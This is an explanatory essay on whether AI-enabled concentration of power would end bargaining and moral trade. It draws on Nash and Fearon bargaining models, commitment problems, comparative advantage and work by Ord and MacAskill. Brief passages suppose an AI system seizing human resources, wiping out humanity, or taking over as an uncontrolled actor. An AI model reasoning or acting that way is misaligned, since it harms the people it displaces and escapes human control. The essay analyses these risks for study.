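# Power concentration from advanced AI and its effect on political bargaining

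## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI governance use "AI-enabled concentration of power" to mean the possibility that a few people, or a single company or state, use advanced AI to take over decisions that many people now share. Some of them connect this possibility with an idea from economics and moral philosophy, that people who disagree about what is valuable can all do well by trading and compromising. The combined claim has two parts. The first is that if one person, group, company or state held nearly all power, trade and compromise between people with different values would largely stop. The second is that advanced AI makes such an outcome likely enough to matter.

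Either part of the claim can be true without the other. Suppose that a sole ruler would ignore everyone else's values, but that competitors in AI development always catch up with the leader. Concentration would then be harmful but unlikely. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists several reasons it might not happen, such as a low ceiling on what AI can do, or voters, courts and the press defending the power they have. Now suppose that one actor does win, but that anyone with enough time and good advice would arrive at the same moral views. Concentration would then be likely but mostly harmless, because the ruler would choose roughly what everybody else would have chosen. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers believed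 something like this, but they argue against it.

The two parts of the claim are logically independent, but a single fact can bear on both. If machines did all the work, a leader could gain an advantage without followers and would also have less reason to make deals with them.

### Power and bargaining

The word "power" has two main senses. Power-to is the ability to produce effects, as when someone with a car and a licence can get to the coast. Power-over is the ability to make others comply, as when an employer can bring in staff on a Saturday when they would rather stay at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt wrote about power-to, and Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote about power-over. Theorists dispute whether power-over is a kind of power-to or something different. Several,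 including Steven Lukes in his later work, hold that power is a potential its owner may never use, so that a ruler who leaves everyone alone is still powerful.

AI affects how the two senses are related. Large undertakings have so far required large numbers of willing people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Someone directing a large enough AI workforce could do comparable things without persuading other people or giving them orders, and so could stop needing them.

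A power-holder is a person or group that others must bargain with because they need its consent or resources. When no party wins a majority in an election, a small party whose votes would complete a coalition is a power-holder. If the largest party gains twenty more seats, the small party may lose that position even though its own seats and voters haven't changed.

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates bargaining with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want a sale and disagree only about the price. The £20,000 difference is their gain from trade, or surplus. The set of prices that both prefer to no deal is the bargaining range.

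An outside option is what a party gets if there is no agreement. Muthoo's examples include another buyer's fixed offer on Aruna's house and what each spouse would get from a divorce when a married couple negotiates over chores. The outside option sets the limits of the bargaining range. If the other buyer offers Aruna £60,000, Mohan has to pay at least that, and the range shrinks to between £60,000 and £70,000. If the other buyer offers £75,000, no range is left.

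Philosophers use the term "moral trade" for an exchange between people with different moral views that improves the world by each person's own standards. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob cares a great deal about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

### What counts as extreme concentration

Power is extremely concentrated when one actor, or a very small group, can decide the main questions about the future without anyone else's consent. Hadshar's wording is close to this. Stead and Hobbs use a narrower definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They start from Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance, and they require that AI lets an actor acquire such power, that the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result becomes so entrenched that nobody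 can contest or reverse it. These conditions are sensible for people whose job is to prevent harm, but they almost rule out harmless concentration by definition. They also make permanence part of the meaning, when it is a further prediction with its own term, lock-in, which means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

Great inequality of wealth is not enough to count as power concentration. Hadshar notes that the three richest men in the world are worth around $1 trillion between them, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Yet those three men still need courts to uphold their property, employees to turn up, customers to buy and governments to let them operate. Conversely, a ruler with total control might give everyone a generous income, leaving people rich by present standards but with no say in anything.

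A world government would not necessarily concentrate power just because it is a single government. If its officials depend on voters, a legislature and courts, many people hold power through it, and their representatives have to bargain with one another much as they do in national parliaments.

The term "singleton" causes the most trouble. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible and enforced a few background rules. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if everyone followed it and favoured others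 who did. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own ends.

All singletons can solve coordination problems across the whole world, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space. Bostrom thought that one would more likely than not form eventually, and saw the main danger in the whole world depending on a single order. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but if a singleton goes bad, there is no outside state to do any of this.

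A singleton is defined by how many agencies are at the top, and extreme concentration by how few people need to agree. Either can exist without the other. A democratic world republic is a singleton without extreme concentration. If two dictators divided the planet and neither could overrule the other, power would be extremely concentrated without a singleton, and they would still have to bargain with each other. Bostrom's list of coordination problems also illustrates the difference. It includes the danger that a small elite gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources, which a singleton could prevent if people set it up early enough.

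### How power stands today

Nobody has extreme power now by this definition. 80,000 Hours supports this by noting that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

These numbers have held up, except that the United States now produces slightly more than a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. Gallup puts its share at roughly 26%, the European Union's at 18% and China's at 17%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. After adjusting for price differences between countries, China has the largest share, about a fifth, and no country reaches a quarter. On this measure, China's output is $11.7 trillion larger than that of the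 United States, according to IMF figures tabulated by Statistics Times (2026).

Hadshar's example of a company is Walmart, with revenue of $680 billion, equal to about 0.6% of world GDP. This comparison overstates Walmart's share of the world economy, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while GDP counts only the value that each business adds.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 billion people in autocracies, 74% of the world's population, and 2.2 billion in democracies. Only 0.6 billion live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also check the executive. Twenty years earlier, the world's population was split evenly between autocracy and democracy. This is a large change in how countries are run, but it has not concentrated power on a world scale, because the rulers of the 92 autocracies have to reckon with one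 another and with 87 democracies.

Control of the inputs to AI is far more concentrated than control of the world economy. Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. But different firms dominate different stages, so each needs the others, and all of them need permission from governments.

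One might object to measuring power by shares. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, held that power is a relation, not something people own in larger or smaller amounts. On her account, power in industrial societies can be widely dispersed while some groups still dominate others. This is a good reason not to assume that the present distribution is fair. It is a weaker objection to the claim about bargaining, because that claim concerns a relation, namely who needs whose consent, and shares are only a rough sign of it.

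### What AI could change, and four test cases

Two developments could change the present distribution of power. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. It would reduce the need for other people's labour. The second is an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that begins once AI does the research that improves AI. This could put one developer far ahead of the rest.

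Hadshar cites a 2023 survey, which is old for this field, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116. The gap between these dates is so wide that neither deserves much trust. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

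A dictator who rules one country does not meet the definition, because other states can act without the dictator's permission and, as Stead and Hobbs point out, heads of state have always had to keep the support of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials. A dictator of the whole world whose orders were carried out by AI systems would meet it easily.

Formal titles are a poor guide to how much power a company's executives hold. Hadshar sketches a fictional future in which two AI companies supply the systems that draft proposals for a US government council, evaluate the options and filter what council members learn. By 2035 the executives could seize the council and dictate terms to other nations, but they have no need to, since every major decision already goes their way. Power counts as extremely concentrated here because no one could refuse the executives, even though no coup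 has taken place and the council still meets.

A single dominant democracy is harder to classify. It fits the definition in its relations with other countries, where it is one actor that needs nobody's consent. Inside the country, a government that still has to win votes and obey courts must bargain with many people. Foreigners would depend on what those people happened to care about, but a wide range of values would still influence decisions. The difference between a dominant country and a dominant small group came up in an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found this plausible for the country, but thought that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same.

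The milder verdict on a dominant democracy therefore holds only while its internal checks remain strong. Those checks can weaken quickly. Nord and colleagues find that their index of legislative constraints on the US executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a hundred years, while the electoral parts of American democracy remained stable.

The last case is an AI system that nobody controls. If the system has goals and can impose them, it is an actor, so the definition covers it. However, 80,000 Hours treats AI takeover as a separate problem, though it concedes that many scenarios would mix the two. Most of the arguments about rulers and their motives also concern human beings. If people instead lose influence to many competing systems and no one steers the result, power is not concentrated in this sense, because nobody decides the main questions.

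### Where the claim comes from

The second part of the claim is older than the first. Bostrom's note on singletons, published in a journal in 2006, described how an agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use it to keep others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let an actor achieve complete world domination.

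In August 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse connected power concentration with trade in a Forethought essay on whether people with different moral views could reach a very good future by bargaining. They named concentration of power as one possible obstacle, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. A separate argument is that a ruler who needs nothing from others will not bargain with them. Even if ten rulers bargained hard with each other, most of humanity's values might have no advocate. And if a sole ruler happened to hold the correct view, the lack of bargaining would do much less harm.

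## What happens to a bargain when one side needs nothing from the other

Few actors need nothing from other people, but one side can come to need the other less. How bargaining then changes depends on how well each side could manage without a deal and on whether either can trust the other to keep one.

### How outside options shape a deal

In Muthoo's house sale, any price between £50,000 and £70,000 suited both Aruna and Mohan. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one agreement from such a range. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), where u1 and u2 are how much each side values the agreement, and d1 and d2 are how much each values its outside option. Each bracket is one side's gain from agreeing. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so whenever both can gain, the rule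 picks an agreement from which both do.

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions he thought a reasonable rule should meet, and it is the only rule that meets them all. A reasonable rule should never pick an agreement when another would suit both sides better. It should treat sides in identical positions identically. Its choice should not depend on the units used to measure satisfaction, and that choice should stay the same if options it would not have picked are removed.

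Suppose two parties divide 100 units of resources and each values every unit equally. The rule then gives each party its outside option plus half of what remains.

| Outside options | Units left to share | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 60 | 50 and 50 |
| 80 and 5 | 15 | 87.5 and 12.5 |
| 99 and 0 | 1 | 99.5 and 0.5 |

Even when the parties' outside options are worth 99 and 0, some deal is better for both than no deal. The weaker party still gets half of the gain, but the total gain is now only one unit. As power becomes more concentrated, deals remain possible, but the weaker party gains less and less from them, until it gains almost nothing.

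This result hardly depends on Nash's choice of rule. A party that can get 99 units alone will refuse anything less, so the other can get at most one unit from any agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different axioms to derive a solution in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. For parties who value every unit equally, it gives the same divisions as Nash's. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also reaches an equal split of the gain, using a model in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that talks collapse. In that model, a more risk-averse side gets less than half.

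This hurts weak parties, because they are usually harmed most by a breakdown. Suppose the weaker party's satisfaction rises only with the square root of what it gets, so that its first gains matter most. With outside options of 99 and 0, Nash's rule gives it a third of a unit instead of a half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it slightly more, 0.38.

So far the outside options have been fixed, but a party may be able to change them. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cover threats. When both sides value every unit equally, each side's share is 50 plus half the difference between its own outside option and the other's. A party therefore gains as much from lowering the other side's outside option by one unit as from raising its own by one. If the party with 80 units can credibly threaten to destroy the other's 5, the division moves from 87.5 and 12.5 to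 90 and 10, even if the party never carries out the threat. A threat that would also hurt the party making it can still increase that party's share. For example, if carrying out the threat would take 1 unit from the threatener and 3 from the other side, the threatener's share rises by 1.

A rapid improvement in AI could change both sides' outside options at once. If a leader's machines do the work it used to buy from other people, then without a deal the leader can do better than before and those people do worse. The speed of this change doesn't matter in this model, because only the final outside options affect the bargain.

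Growth helps the weaker side through bargaining only to the extent that it makes that side's cooperation more valuable. Suppose AI increases the total from 100 units to 100,000. If the weaker side's cooperation still adds 1% of the total, that side gets half of the 1%, or 500 units, which is ten times what each of two equals gets from 100. But it gets only half a unit, as before, if its cooperation still adds just one unit. Anything more would depend on the stronger side's goodwill.

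### When the alternative to a deal is war

States that fail to agree may fight, whereas a buyer and seller who can't agree on a house sale just part ways. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the observation that war is costly, so there should be some peaceful division that both states prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A cA and B cB. These costs are relative to the stakes, so even a small war has a high cost for a state that has little to gain from winning.

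On average, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. The width of this bargaining range equals the two sides' combined cost of war.

For evenly matched states with costs of 0.1 each, the shares for A that both sides would accept instead of war range from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.95 and its cost of fighting falls to 0.02, perhaps because machines do most of the fighting, while B's cost stays at 0.1. The range then runs from 0.93 to 1, the whole prize, so B can get at most 0.07. War is worth −0.05 to B, so B would rather hand over everything than fight. With these outside options, Nash's rule gives A 0.99 and B 0.01.

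A large advantage in AI could produce a peaceful world in which one side has conceded nearly everything. This could happen even if both sides act rationally, and anyone who looked only at the number of wars would miss the problem.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough. The last assumption looks doubtful for something like control of a superintelligent machine. Fearon, though, thought that states could nearly always find something to add or trade, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Mafia families have also used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if nobody can divide the prize, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war,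 because they would avoid the fighting, but it is hard to get the loser to accept the result.

Fearon argues that wars happen partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how they planned to win. A government with a secret AI-built cyberweapon would face the same difficulty, because the target would learn from a demonstration what to repair.

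### Why a fast shift in power breaks promises

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know everything. In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. A rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its neighbour, and the neighbour would like to accept. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*.

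Powell models this with two sides who divide a new benefit in every period. Neither can commit to a future division, and either can fight for all current and future benefits, though fighting destroys part of them.

Suppose the benefit is 1 unit per period and a war would destroy 20% of it from then on. The rising side has a 30% chance of winning a war now, but an 80% chance from the next period onwards. Both sides value a benefit next period at 90% of the same benefit now.

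If the declining side fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period. If it waits, the rising side will soon be able to insist on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, leaving at most 0.36. To avoid a fight, the rising side can offer all of today's unit, which is 0.44 more than the declining side would get today by fighting. But the declining side then gets 0.20 less than by fighting in every later period, and by the fourth period it would have done better to fight.

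A binding promise by the rising side to give the other side 0.56 for ever would solve the problem. The rising side would keep 0.44, much more than the 0.24 it can expect from a war today. Both sides want this deal, but it fails because the rising side will have no reason to honour it.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. In symbols:

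δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

B is the present value of the whole stream of benefits, M1 and M2 are what the rising and declining sides can secure by force, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. If both sides are very patient and power shifts only once, this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of victory and d is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, Δ(1 − d) is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the declining side fights.

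The speed of the shift in power matters a great deal in this model. If the rising side's chance of victory went from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten equal steps, with the same 90% weight on the next period, the two sides could stay at peace, because the rising side could make concessions gradually while it still had reason to make them. If war would destroy at least half of everything, even the most sudden shift could not meet the model's condition for war, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

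Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders before 1914 worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press its advantage there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this prospect made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

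Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a leap in capability too rapid for rivals to match and a way to undermine nuclear deterrents. But a rival that sees such a leap coming has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals failed to grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

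The nuclear part of their argument fits Powell's condition well. As long as a war between nuclear powers would destroy most of what they are fighting over, even a sudden shift in power gives no reason to start one. The danger comes from a rival who thinks that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a few data centres would stay limited, because then the expected destruction (d) looks small while the shift in power (Δ) remains large.

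The importance of this mechanism depends on how fast AI changes the balance of power. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare", so past experience offers few close parallels. An intelligence explosion that stayed inside one country could be such a shift, while AI that spread through many economies over decades would look more like a series of small shifts.

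The weaker side can lose its share even when power shifts slowly. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. If power changes smoothly as territory changes hands, the states never fight. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the weaker side would rather concede than fight. Computing capacity resembles such territory because states bargain over it and it may also determine who is stronger in the next round. A government that gave up its access to advanced chips a little at a time might never reach a point where resistance seemed worthwhile.

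People who expect to meet again often keep their word because a cheat loses future business. That incentive weakens when one betrayal can end the relationship. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of retaliation is useless because the victim will be dead. A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, would undermine promises between states in the same way, because the betrayed state could not retaliate.

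Fearon argues that the rising side can address this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. An AI leader could likewise share computing capacity or access to its models, and would find this easiest under a deal made before anyone knew who would win. Unlike a promise, a transfer of power can still protect the recipient after the leader's intentions change.

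### Why rulers cannot sell their power

States face a commitment problem with each other because no government stands above them. A similar problem arises inside a state if the ruler controls the courts. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu considered why societies keep institutions that leave nearly everyone poorer. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing and courts enforce contracts, people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome regardless of who owns what at the start. If the theorem applied to political power, citizens could pay a wasteful ruler to leave.

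Suppose a country produces 100 units a year under a ruler who takes 40, and would produce 150 if the ruler left. The citizens could offer the ruler a pension of 50 units a year to leave. The ruler would gain 10, and the citizens would have 100 instead of 60. But once the ruler has given up the army and the courts, the citizens could save 50 a year by stopping the pension, and no one could make them pay, so a ruler who foresees this will refuse the offer.

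Reversing the offer doesn't help. The ruler could keep power and promise to tax less in return for some payment, but could then break that promise, because the only courts that might enforce it are the ruler's own. The citizens could pay everything in advance, but few populations could raise a sum worth decades of taxes, and the ruler could confiscate it if they did. Acemoglu argues that contracts depend on enforcement by the state, which cannot reliably enforce them against whoever controls it.

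Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that participants reached better collective outcomes when they had more opportunities to commit, even when doing so required redistributing political power. But laboratory stakes are small, and the experimenter can enforce the rules, while a ruler's subjects have no comparable enforcer to appeal to.

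AI could make the problem worse for both sides of such a sale. If controlling AI systems meant controlling the army, the police and the economy, the ruler would demand more for giving up that control and would have more to fear afterwards. The same problem would arise if a company offered the public a yearly dividend in return for accepting its dominance. Once the company no longer needed workers, customers or a friendly government, it could stop paying the dividend whenever it chose. Elites have sometimes made their promises believable by giving up some power at the same time, as when they extended the vote under threat of revolt.

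AI might also help both sides keep an agreement, if they could verify that a system would enforce it and neither could reprogram the system later. But someone who already controlled all the AI systems would have little reason to accept such an arrangement.

### Would comparative advantage keep trade going?

According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, a strong party can still gain from trading with a weak one. Even when one party is better at producing everything, both can gain because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make.

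Two economies can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. For example, an automated economy might be able to make 1,000 computer chips or 1,000 tonnes of food in a day, while a village can make 1 chip or 4 tonnes of food. If the village sells its 4 tonnes of food for 2 chips, it gets twice as many chips as it could have made itself. The automated economy saves 2 chips, because it would have had to give up 4 to grow that much food.

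This arithmetic correctly shows that a more productive party can gain from trade, but it compares trade only with leaving the village alone. Suppose the automated economy could make 10 chips a day by taking over the village's land and electricity. Trade brings the automated economy 2 chips a day, so it would gain more from seizure if taking them used up fewer than 8 chips a day, averaged over time.

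A stronger party that cares only about its own gain will prefer trade if what it gains from trading, plus what it would lose by seizing the weaker party's property, exceeds what it loses by tolerating the weaker party. Courts, armed defenders or allies make property secure by increasing the losses from seizure. Where property is insecure and seizure would bring almost no losses, trade continues only if the stronger party gains more from it than it loses by tolerating the weaker party.

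*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an extreme example in which a person can make a hundred cat videos a day and an AI system could make vastly more with the same resources. If the world were going to last only a day, the system would try to take those resources even with a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of success. The attempt makes sense if the system would lose only the hundred videos by failing and would gain more than five million by succeeding. Comparative advantage gives the system a reason to trade with people who are already protected by guarantees, but it doesn't add to that protection. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a strong enough party can force people to produce what it wants without paying them.

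The best argument that trade would continue is that conflict would harm the stronger side too. *AI alignment through comparative advantage* suggests that an AI system might prefer trade because in a fight people could switch it off, destroy many of its resources or tie it up in a long struggle. This is Fearon's bargaining range again, and the argument is sound when one party is only moderately stronger. It weakens as the gap in power grows, and the paper concedes that a highly superintelligent system could probably wipe out humanity without much risk to itself. A person or company that commanded such a system would be in a similar position, as far as material self-interest goes.

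A stronger party that leaves rivals in place gives up the land they occupy and may also have to guard against them for ever. Powell shows that this alone can lead to war when both sides have to pay for arms, because at least one of them prefers to fight if deterring attacks costs more than a war would. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Cheap automated defences could reduce this motive for war by making it less expensive to guard against weaker neighbours. But if the same machines also make conquest cheap, it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

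Even people whose property is safe may find that their work no longer supports them. Tabarrok argues in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that human labour would keep some value. One commenter replied that this holds only if AGI remains too expensive or scarce to take over every task, which Tabarrok does not establish. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still have a place in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person could do something useful, but not that the wage would exceed the cost of food. If a machine can do a day's human work for 50 cents of electricity, an employer will pay a person about 50 cents for it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* adds that the employer might not offer even that, because people may use valuable inputs less efficiently than machines and dealing with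 people has its own costs.

People who owned land or shares in an automated economy could still live very well without working, and a second commenter on Tabarrok's essay noted that rising wealth per person has historically gone with rising welfare. But income from property lasts only while someone upholds the owner's claim to it. Courts, voters and rival states can all discourage seizure when power is dispersed, while a ruler who needs nobody's consent can decide whether to honor the claim.

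## Trade between moral views, and how many power-holders it needs

In the examples so far, the parties to a bargain wanted things for themselves, such as a house, a province or a supply of computer chips. People also care about what happens in places they will never visit, and they disagree about what should happen there. One person wants fewer animals on farms, another wants more wilderness, and a third wants as many happy people as possible. When MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about concentrated power, they are mostly thinking of trade between people with aims like these.

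### Exchanges between people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) introduced the idea of moral trade. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight global poverty. Paul eats meat because it is slightly more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time.

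Both gain by their own standards, though neither has changed the other's mind. Paul makes a small sacrifice, and several hundred dollars a year go to the cause he cares about. Victoria gives more than she would have for the sake of the poor alone, but she roughly doubles her own effect on animal suffering.

People can make such trades even when they oppose each other on an issue, provided they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights campaign and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own side. They should still agree if they both think a dollar to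 Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria cannot monitor what Paul eats, though they could put money into escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. It is harder for her to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, in which case she gains nothing from the trade. No contract can settle that, and Paul may not know himself.

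The best-known real cases come from legislatures. An independent senator who holds the balance of power can support several government bills in return for the policy they care about most. Like the small coalition party described earlier, the senator can do this only while the government needs their vote.

Governments and charities make such trades too. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia in return set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed, according to Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*

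Pelc also asked 4,300 Americans, shortly before the 2024 presidential election, about deals like Rebecca and Christopher's. Large majorities were open to such deals, even between supporters and opponents of abortion rights, though more people accepted deals between Democrats and Republicans. The most common worry was that the other side would not keep its word. People with stronger views were less willing to trade, which counts against the hope that a small, committed minority will improve the world through trade. But respondents were answering questions about an unfamiliar idea, and people who stood to gain a great deal might answer differently.

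### A minority with better values

The argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* begins from the assumption that a near-best future is a narrow target, so that people are unlikely to reach one by accident. It then has four steps:

1. Most people with power will not come to hold the best values and act on them, even under good conditions.
2. A minority might.
3. By trading with everyone else, this minority could secure much of what it values.
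4. If nobody from the minority holds power, the world loses most of this.

People with very different outlooks already agree on a great deal, and nearly everyone favours health, wealth and freedom. Many people therefore doubt the pessimism about convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this agreement is weak evidence about people's final aims, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences can both support curing malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in them.

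Some of today's moral agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If outside pressure produced the agreement, people may stop agreeing once the pressure ends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that better reasoning would lead people to the same moral views, even with help from superintelligent advisers and whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast number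 that nobody has yet had.

Wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence, since some of them reinvest money they will give away later. But it doesn't suggest that people a million times richer would spend most of their money on others.

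The second step has much less support. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly treat it as a possibility to explore, and they count any minority larger than about one person in a million. Nobody has shown that anyone will arrive at the best values, though it is more plausible that one person in a million will than that most people will.

The third step depends on people wanting different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could buy most of the coins with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

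Suppose most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a few are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, even if the utilitarians started with very little power. Groups could also trade because some care more about the near future or are more willing to take risks, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

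Two moral views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, so groups that hold them don't need to divide territory. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent systems to make contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would remove Ord's worry about cheating, at least among parties strong enough to insist on them.

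The last step has a gap. If chance alone picked the rulers, a small group would be more likely than a large one to contain nobody with the best values, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. On average, people with the best values would hold the same share of power whatever the group's size. A commenter called OscarD raised this point in reply to *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) and suggested how to repair the argument.

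Suppose 1% of people hold the best values. A ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of them and creating a near-best world, so a random ruler achieves 1% of the possible value on average. If power stays with everyone, the minority is certain to have 1% of it. Without trade, that would also achieve 1% of the possible value, so concentrating power would not lower the average. But if the minority can use its 1% of power to secure half of what it values through trade, dispersed power achieves fifty times as much value as a random ruler does on average.

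The case against concentration therefore requires that the first small share of power held by people with good values achieves far more than later shares of the same size. MacAskill replied that this was the intended argument. A second reason to oppose concentration, which OscarD also mentioned, is that people who seek power may have worse values than average. If so, the lottery overstates the chance that a sole ruler would have good values.

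MacAskill's personal guess is that a future in which humanity survives will achieve 5–10% of the value it could have, leaving aside risks of extreme suffering. MacAskill's earlier estimate was below 1%, and arguments like the one about trade were part of the reason for the increase. Even so, MacAskill does not expect trade to achieve most of the value of the best possible future.

### Where trade gains little

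The Milky Way bargain works because most people in the example have diminishing preferences. Once they have one galaxy full of flourishing people, they care little about another, so they will give up the rest for little in return. People with linear preferences value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. If two groups have linear preferences and want to fill every galaxy with different things, each galaxy one group gains is a galaxy the other loses. They could still gain a little from trade if they differ over timing or risk.

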